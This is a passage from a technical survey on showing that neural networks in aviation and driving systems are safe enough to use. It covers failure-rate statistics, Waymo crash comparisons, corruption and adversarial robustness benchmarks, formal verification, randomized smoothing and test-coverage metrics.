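Pai also estimates how many images it takes to check the per-image rate. The answer comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a measured average can stray from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerable measurement error and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, which is half the gap between the required 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. These values require about 26,400 independent images. The bound is pessimistic, and other methods can use fewer images.

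The limit on whole encounters is tested by counting independent encounters. If the probability of leaving a sign unconfirmed is q, the chance of getting through n encounters without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 2 × 10⁻⁴, this chance falls to 5% at about 15,000 encounters, or roughly 3/q. Confirming every sign in 15,000 encounters therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the system's failure rate is below the limit. At two signs per flight, the test takes 7,500 flights. If one failure occurs, the number of encounters needed rises to about 23,700. Counting the 12 images of each encounter separately would give 180,000 images but no additional evidence about encounters.

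Many acceptable systems would fail this test. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a failure, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. To pass, a developer must either build a system much better than the requirement or run a longer test that allows a few failures.

This was a minor hazard with a lenient limit. Aviation applies a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to catastrophic failures of large aircraft, and by the same approximation, showing that a system meets it would take about three billion failure-free hours. Nobody can run a test that long, so for severe hazards something else, such as a second, separate safeguard, has to keep the network's contribution to the failure rate small.

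### The operational profile

It may seem odd to give a network with fixed weights a failure probability at all, since it always returns the same answer for the same image. The randomness is in the images it meets. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 otherwise. A failure rate is meaningful only for a given operational profile P(x), the distribution that describes how often each condition occurs in use.

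For example, suppose the sign system fails in one of 100,000 clear encounters and one of 200 foggy ones. At an airport with fog 1% of the time, it fails in about 6 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters and meets the limit. The same system fails in about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters at an airport with fog 5% of the time, which exceeds the limit. The bound from 15,000 encounters is likewise valid only for the mix of conditions in those encounters.

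*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates this failure probability for classifiers. The method divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates what share of each region the network misclassifies, and weights the regions by the operational profile. Ordinary operational testing would check only individual inputs, not how the network behaves on slightly altered versions of them. An earlier version of the model appeared in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which argues that a reliability estimate without such robustness evidence is unconvincing. The extended paper applies the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

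Pai calls this approach bottom-up, in contrast to his own top-down derivation. The two complement each other, because the top-down derivation gives the failure rate that a network must achieve and the bottom-up approach estimates the rate it does achieve. However, the estimate is only as good as the profile it is based on, and for camera images there are far too many regions to examine them all.

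### Adding earlier evidence

The figure of 15,000 encounters is calculated as if engineers knew nothing about the system before the test. In a Bayesian estimate, they state what they already believe about the failure rate, then update it with the test results. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* proposes a conservative version for neural networks. Engineers state only the part of their prior belief that they can support with evidence from development, and the method uses the worst case consistent with that part.

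In an example with invented numbers, the engineers are 90% confident before the test that the sign system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the rate is exactly 10⁻⁴ with 90% probability and just above the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 10% probability. After n encounters without a failure, the odds that the system meets the limit are about 9 × e^(n/10,000) to 1. They reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after about 7,500 encounters, half the earlier number.

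If the initial confidence is only 50%, the same calculation gives about 29,000 encounters, more than the simple test. The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence of 90%. Engineers have to justify that figure as carefully as the test itself, and a good result on an unrepresentative data set would be weak evidence for it.

### Separate estimates for separate situations

Even with the right profile, a single failure rate can hide a condition in which the network hardly works. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) therefore keep a separate Bayesian estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. They trained a recent detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and grouped its results on detecting people by weather and time of day.

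| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 |

The estimates include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure per situation, so the last row is (5 + 1) / (22 + 2). This keeps tiny samples from producing extreme values. For example, the test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, but the estimated recall is 0.33 instead of zero, with a high stated uncertainty.

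If treated as independent cases, only 22 people are compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.44. Even the upper end is well below 0.65, so the weakness in fog is probably real. However, several of the people may appear in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker than 22 independent cases would be. Herd and colleagues recommend either collecting more data for fog or keeping the system out of it.

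Weighting the situations by frequency and combining them gives an overall recall of 0.65 again, but with a stated uncertainty 21 times that of the simple pooled estimate. The pooled estimate looks precise because it doesn't account for how little is known about the rare situations and how often they occur.

The method is limited in practice because the number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, most of which would contain no data. Herd and colleagues also note that their estimates weight old observations the same as new ones, count a distant pedestrian the same as a near one, and leave out any situation that nobody thought to define.

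The paper envisages estimates that draw on data from vehicles in use. A manufacturer can run a network in "shadow mode", in which it processes real camera images but does not control the car. This tests the network in many realistic conditions, provided that someone can establish what was actually in front of the car.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

The crash rate of cars in service provides more direct evidence of safety. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to provide enough of this evidence. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule n ≈ 3/q, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Test fleets of the time could not cover that distance in any reasonable period, so this became a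 standard argument for seeking other evidence, which Herd and colleagues still cite.

Showing that a system is unsafe takes far less driving. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. At that rate, a few thousand miles are enough to detect the problem.

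Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is nearly the mileage needed to test a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
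|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few events, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For deaths alone, Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference. The 275 million miles would be enough only if the fleet had no deaths, and that figure is based on a national rate that includes motorways.

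The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It uses the crash reports that US regulators require from companies with automated vehicles. These include trivial contacts that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. From 2021 to 2024, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

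The intervals widen when the researchers divide the 64 crashes by type. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle at 0.09 times the human rate, but only two such crashes occurred, and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.37. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio is 1.19 and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's rate could be much lower or much higher than the human rate. By city, Waymo's rate was about a quarter of the human rate in Phoenix, about two thirds of it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes.

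### How far to trust the comparison

The estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the choice of human comparison group. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes for the city, and the IIHS figures give 76%. Both reductions are large, but a safety argument that quotes either one needs to state the benchmark.

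Insurance claims offer a comparison that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's first 25.3 million miles produced 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human driving overall, and 90% fewer than human driving in the newest cars. Modern safety features therefore explain little of the difference.

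Empty cars explain more of the difference in injuries, because about half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the severity of crashes across all driverless operators with that of human crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless vehicles, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

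The companies write the crash accounts themselves, which is a harder problem to correct. Jang had a language model classify the accounts and compared the results with the separately recorded points of contact. Those records indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the text. The accounts also leave out facts such as police attendance. Teoh and colleagues relied on human readers, who may be more careful, but they were reading the same kind of account.

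Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than human drivers is not enough to make a fleet "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They also limit their findings to the vehicles and places they studied. Quartz (2026) reports a similar reservation from analysts, who point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for other companies.

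None of these objections is nearly enough to cancel the difference. Several methods with different flaws all show that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same areas, which is strong evidence about the whole service as it has operated so far.

### From the fleet back to the network

The same record is very weak evidence about any one network in the car. A crash rate depends on the cameras, the other sensors, the planner, the maps, the remote staff who advise the car and how everyone else on the road behaves. In the IIHS sample, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 14% of the crashes that a person might have reported. If a laser scanner finds nearly every pedestrian that the camera network misses, cars could have almost the same number of crashes whether that network misses 1% of pedestrians or 5%. The difference would appear only when the scanner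 failed too, or after the manufacturer removed it to save money.

The record also mixes many versions of the software. Waymo pools all its driverless miles because smaller portions would have less statistical power, and it decides whether a new release is safe enough by a separate assessment before deployment. It needs that assessment because a single version may drive too few miles to show that it is safe. Waymo (2026) reports that it currently drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a version that stayed in service for a month would cover about 17 million miles. A month without a death would show only that the version causes fewer than about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Even a month without a serious injury would barely show an improvement on human drivers.

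The record arguably still counts as evidence when the software changes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's latest figures, which cover nearly five times the distance, show the same percentage. Because this result has held through many releases and several new cities, it is evidence that Waymo's process for developing and approving software works. It supports confidence in the next version only as long as that process stays the same, and it cannot rule out that a retrained network has become worse at handling a rare situation.

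Recorded encounters are more useful than crash-free miles for testing a single network. If an airline has stored the images from 15,000 sign encounters, engineers can run a retrained network on all of them overnight and count the unconfirmed signs. They cannot replay 271 million miles of traffic this way, because a car with different software would have braked and steered differently, and other drivers would have reacted to it. But as with any reused test set, the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴ becomes less reliable each time developers adjust the network in response to the result.

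## Robustness: disturbance tests and mathematical proofs

Replaying stored images tests a network only in conditions that someone has recorded. Engineers test other conditions by adding artificial noise or weather to the images, or by making small changes chosen to cause errors, and then counting the wrong answers. These tests can miss harmful changes and so make a network look more robust than it is. For very small changes, engineers can sometimes prove that nothing within a stated limit alters the answer. A sound proof rules out every harmful change within that limit, but it covers a much narrower range of disturbances than tests do.

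### Errors on corrupted images

The best-known test of ordinary disturbances is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each type comes in five strengths. An early version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the corruption error (CE) for one type by comparison with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

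CE = Σ E_s(network) / Σ E_s(AlexNet)

E_s is the error rate at strength s, and both sums run over the five strengths. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values.

Suppose AlexNet's error rates in fog are 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and a newer network's are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The sums are 385 and 250, so the newer network's corruption error (CE) is 250/385, or 0.65. But this lower score may only reflect better accuracy on all images. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from each of its fog error rates before summing and dividing. If the clean error rates are 45% for AlexNet and 20% for the newer network, the sums fall to 160 and 150, and the relative error is 0.94. The newer network makes about a third fewer errors in fog, but fog raises its error rate almost as much as it raises AlexNet's.

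Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks, where relative robustness to corruption hardly changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet designs. The absolute error rate matters more for an acceptance threshold, since a pedestrian missed in fog is in danger however well the network performs on a clear day. The relative error is more useful for checking whether engineers have reduced the network's sensitivity to corruption.

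ImageNet-C is meant to measure how networks handle corruptions they have not seen, so its rules forbid training on any of the 75 combinations of type and strength. If a carmaker adds artificial fog to its training images, the fog score is still evidence about that kind of fog, but no longer about unforeseen disturbances. The mCE weights all 15 types equally, whereas a car's operating domain may have plenty of rain and no snow. Published scores are not always directly comparable, because researchers have used slightly different versions of the test, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out.

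### Deliberate changes within a limit

Adversarial tests look for the worst disturbance instead of a typical one. The tester sets a limit ε on how far each colour value in the image may move, and an attack program searches within that limit for a change that makes the network wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly for every permitted change δ:

robust accuracy = share of images x with f(x + δ) = y for all δ with max|δᵢ| ≤ ε

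Here f is the network and y is the correct label. A common limit on the disturbance is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. People rarely notice such a change.

No program can try every permitted change. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, but a harmful change may exist even if the attack finds none. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, while a safety argument needs a lower limit.

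RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by this measure. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. If someone has found a stronger test for a particular network, RobustBench lists that result too. The table shows some of its entries for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, with the disturbance limit at or very near 8/255.

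| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Under the strongest known test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Current leader (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
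| Jacobian regularization (2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |

The first row shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of this weakness. Almost all the progress since has come from adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the network during training and teach it the correct answers for them. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* traces a rise in accuracy under attack from 44% to 71% over six years, and the best results required very large amounts of computing. On RobustBench's harder list for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top network reaches only 42.66%.

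### Scores that fell

The defences in the last four rows looked better before someone tested them harder. MeanSparse would rank first on its AutoAttack score, but a test designed for its added component lowered it to second. Stable Neural ODE lost seven points, and k-Winners-Take-All lost more than half of its score. The Jacobian method appeared at a leading conference as a way to make networks robust, but AutoAttack found a harmful change for nearly every image. In a large re-test of published defences, AutoAttack gave lower scores than the original papers reported in almost every case.

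Many attacks follow the network's gradient, which indicates how the output responds to small changes in the input. Some defences distort the gradient without removing the harmful inputs, so these attacks fail although the network is no safer. This problem is known as gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) includes an automatic check for masking, which detected 11 of 12 known cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

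*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a way to test the attacks. It gives each attack the same limit on computation, then compares the smallest harmful change that attack finds with the smallest found by any of the tested attacks. This identifies weak attacks, but it can't detect a harmful change that they all miss.

Even a perfect attack would leave doubts about the benchmark. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found AutoAttack too strong to be useful for comparing ordinary networks, because it pushed nearly all of them below 10% accuracy. The paper also repeats earlier criticisms that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. *Auto-ART* tested ten leading CIFAR-10 networks under several limits on the change and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between these limits, so a score under one limit is a poor guide to the score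 under another. A sticker on a road sign, for instance, changes a few values by a lot and falls outside the 8/255 limit.

The limit can also be set too high. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained the network that now leads the list, and they predict that more computing power would raise robust accuracy only to about 90%. In a small experiment, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that attacks should produce only images for which the original label is still correct. Until attacks do so, a network could meet an acceptance threshold of 95% on this test only by giving some answers that most people would call wrong.

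A low score on one narrow metric doesn't make a defence worthless. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made a network considerably more stable under common perturbations. An engineer worried about rain might reasonably keep such a defence, as long as it isn't presented as protection against deliberate attacks.

### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that tries to check all permitted changes to an input at once. It takes a network, a set of possible inputs, a property that the output must have and a time limit. For example, the set might be every image within ε of one test image, and the property might be that the answer remains "pedestrian". The verifier proves that the property holds for the whole set, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

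Most verifiers work by bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how. Let the input x be 0.5, with permitted changes of up to 0.1, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The neurons compute

- a = max(0, 2x − 0.6)
- b = max(0, x − 0.5)

and the output is a − 3b. A positive output means "pedestrian".

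The simplest method gives each neuron its own range. As x varies, a lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and b between 0 and 0.1. The lowest output these ranges allow is 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1, so the proof fails. But a cannot be 0.2 while b is 0.1, because a is smallest when x = 0.4 and b is largest when x = 0.6.

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. In this range, b never exceeds the straight line (x − 0.4)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. The output is therefore at least

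(2x − 0.6) − 3(x − 0.4)/2 = 0.5x

which is never below 0.2. The verifier has now proved the property for every x in the range, although there are infinitely many. If the permitted change were 0.2, the property would be false, since the output at x = 0.3 is 0, and the verifier should return that value as a counterexample.

In larger networks, the straight-line bounds are often too loose. The verifier then splits the problem at neurons like b, whose formula switches between zero and a slope within the range, and handles each side separately. Each case is easier, but k such neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, which is why verifiers run out of time.

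### How much verifiers can settle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures the progress of verification tools using standard problems and equal-cost hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It also settled all 245 problems in a second track.

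The 94% measures the tool's ability, not the safety of the networks, since more than a third of the answers were counterexamples. It also depends on which problems people submitted. Nearly a third of the main track consists of sentence-classification problems on networks with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable weights). The results of α,β-CROWN on some of the test sets vary widely:

| Task of the network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
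|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify German traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Detect objects in very small images | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classify CIFAR-10 images with a small transformer | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classify images after training for provability | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Classify photographs with a large network | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

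The last row is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters. It was also the largest a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers have only about 70,000 parameters, but the winner left 77 of their problems unsettled because their arithmetic is more complicated. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The organizers had little chance of catching a mistake in those proofs, because the people who submitted the problems had removed those with known counterexamples.

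The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging for driving. These networks use weights restricted to two values to save memory, and two of the three classify over 95% of German signs correctly, but nobody proved any robustness property for them. The object detector did much better, but its property is weak because it only requires the detector to still mark the object with at least one sufficiently confident box. This limits missed objects but allows any number of false detections. Its designers had also replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network to make verification possible.

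The aircraft problems are the closest to a real safety claim. Each network has five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and each property covers a whole region of situations rather than small changes to one test image. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and some never finished. Three tools can now prove or disprove all 186 properties, with a limit of about two minutes each. This is possible partly because it is far easier to put bounds on five physical quantities than on the pixels of an image.

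A proof also depends on the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate 955 times, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors and settled 3,108 problems, although its developers had an AI model write the code over two months. A tool with no recorded errors may still have produced false proofs, because these are normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Rounding is another problem, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks compute with rounded numbers. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

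### Certified and tested accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that it stays correct under any disturbance up to size ε. It is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes a small network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two values.

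However, networks simple enough to verify perform much worse. Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained specifically for provable robustness. The better of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for a limit of 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.49%, less than half the 73.71% that the RobustBench leader achieves in tests. Loose proofs explain almost none of this gap, because the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of the images. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 36.83%, so it is less robust than the leader appears to be. It also misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, which would rule it out as a pedestrian detector however good the proofs were.

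At the smaller limit of 2/255, the results are better but less certain. One network has 83.54% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.04% certified accuracy. A wider version has 85.37% and 60.28%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images. Certified accuracy counts those images as failures, so the wider network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The first network's could be as high as 72.62%. Certified accuracy alone therefore cannot show which network is more robust.

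### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network, so it also works for large ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines a new classifier that adds random noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change smaller than

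R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. The original theorem also uses the probability of the second most common answer. This simpler and slightly more cautious version appears in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020).

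The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The most harmful possibility is that all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary directly ahead of the moving cloud. If a share p of the copies is on the right side at first, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre. After the move, the share on the right side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

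This stays above one half, and the answer stays the same, as long as d is less than R. Proving a larger radius requires knowing more about the network than these probabilities.

With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and colour values scaled from 0 to 1, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Spread evenly over all of them, a distance of 0.58 is 0.58/√150,528, or 0.0015 per value, which is less than half of one grey level out of 255. The same distance also allows a change of 8 levels in each of about 340 values, which is a patch of roughly 11 by 10 pixels.

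Engineers can't test every possible noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which replaces p with a lower bound that holds at a chosen confidence level. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.62. If 100,000 copies all give the same answer, R rises only to about 0.95. At 30 frames a second, even 1,000 copies per frame would require 30,000 runs of the network every second.

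More noise gives a larger radius only if the network still recognizes the object through it, and p tends to fall as σ rises. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that find a built-in conflict between accuracy and robustness in smoothed classifiers. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a manufacturer that certifies it in the laboratory but installs the original network in the car to save computing time has no guarantee.

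### From pixel limits to fog and camera movement

Suppose fog raises the grey level of a dark coat from 40 to 120. Each pixel in the coat changes by 80 levels, ten times the limit of 8/255, and thousands of other pixels change too. A proof for that limit does not cover the foggy image, and the network may be right or wrong about it. An image of an unfamiliar vehicle is even further outside the proof's scope, because it is not an altered version of any test image.

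The same problem affects ordinary driving. A verifier proves a property for images close to particular test images, and a new frame from a moving camera will almost never be within 8 grey levels of a test image in every pixel value. For new images, certified accuracy is therefore only a statistical estimate. Like a failure rate, it depends on how well the test images represent the conditions of use.

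Some researchers try to prove properties for semantic perturbations, which are changes with a physical meaning, such as a turn of the camera. One VNN-COMP test set, MetaRoom, uses detailed three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes to calculate how much each pixel can vary as the camera moves. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties and refuted 6. But the camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, which a car at 10 m/s covers in a millionth of a second.

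Another approach places an image generator in front of the network and verifies the two together. The inputs to the combined system are a few meaningful numbers instead of thousands of pixels. In a test set for aircraft taxiing, two inputs give the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and two more represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 problems and proved that the steering output stays within set bounds in 59 of them. In a similar test set, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network estimates that distance. The winning tool proved 8 of the 21 properties in this set and found counterexamples to 12.

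These proofs cover much larger changes than pixel limits do, but only for images the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce fog, or produces it too evenly, the proof does not apply to a foggy runway. Engineers therefore have to show that the generated images match real ones, which again requires tests on recorded data. For an unfamiliar vehicle, there is no input to vary, so a safety argument needs another protection, such as a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving.

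## Coverage and attribution: what the tests exercised and what the network used

Tests and proofs are evidence only about the inputs they include, so engineers also need to know what those inputs leave out. Coverage metrics measure how much of a list of conditions, or of the network's internal states, the tests exercised. Coverage of conditions helps engineers find gaps in their test data, but there is little evidence that higher coverage of internal states helps them find more errors. Attribution metrics measure which parts of an image the network used for its answer.

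### Eight metrics from 2018

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposes eight metrics for four properties: robustness, interpretability (whether people can tell what the network has learned), completeness (whether the data include all important scenarios) and correctness. It gives no acceptance thresholds.

| Metric | What it measures | Properties |
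|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Share of all pairs of conditions, such as rain on tarmac, that the data include | Completeness, correctness |
| Neuron k-activation | Share of the on-off patterns in groups of k neurons that the data trigger | Completeness, correctness |
| Neuron activation pattern | Share of images from one scenario that activate an unusual number of neurons | Robustness, completeness, interpretability |
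| Adversarial confidence loss | Average change in confidence under the worst of several disturbances | Robustness, correctness |
| Scenario-based performance degradation | Performance in each scenario, or overall performance marked down for missing scenarios | Completeness, correctness |
| Interpretation precision | Share of the image areas the network depends on that lie on the object | Interpretability, correctness |
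| Occlusion sensitivity | Share of the object where a small patch can hide it from the network | Robustness, interpretability |
| Weighted confusion | Errors weighted by severity, with a pedestrian taken for background weighted most | Correctness |

Confidence loss is a disturbance test like those for robustness. In the paper's example, the worst of three disturbances lowers the network's confidence in a car from 0.91 to 0.69, a change of −0.22. Weighted confusion resembles the danger-weighted error counts described earlier, but its weights depend on the object's type rather than its distance or speed.

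### Counting pairs of conditions

Scenario coverage starts from a list of conditions. The example in the 2018 paper has three: the weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), the road surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and the road's direction (straight or curvy). There are 9 pairs of weather and surface, 6 of weather and direction, and 6 of surface and direction, so 21 pairs in all. The metric is the share of these pairs that appear somewhere in the data:

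scenario coverage = pairs in the data / all possible pairs

Suppose the data consist of one image of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curvy tarmac road in rain. Each image contains three pairs, and the two images share none, so the coverage is 6/21, or 29%. A third image, of a curvy mud road under cloud, adds three new pairs and raises the coverage to 9/21, or 43%. (The paper once prints the denominator as 2 + 6 + 6, which should be 9 + 6 + 6.)

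Counting pairs keeps the total manageable. With 40 conditions of two values each, there are about a trillion complete scenarios but only 3,120 pairs. However, a test set can cover every pair and still leave out many scenarios. In the example with 21 pairs, nine well-chosen images reach 100% coverage but show only nine of the 18 complete scenarios. If the network fails only when rain, mud and a curve occur together, those nine images may not include that combination. Engineers can count triples instead, which requires more data.

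*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes an open-source toolbox that computes scenario coverage and several of the other metrics. In its example, six photographs of a motorway near Munich vary in weather, time of day, lane, curvature and wetness. They cover 6 of the 72 complete scenarios (8%) but 32 of the 57 pairs of conditions (56%). The tool then calculates which new image would add the most pairs. Here, an image taken from the inner lane of a dry road that bends right, on a cloudy night, would add seven. Engineers can also rule out impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night.

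This suggestion is probably the metric's most practical feature, because a test driver can act on it. Driving more kilometres without a plan may just add thousands of pictures taken in the same sunny conditions.

### High coverage with fog missing

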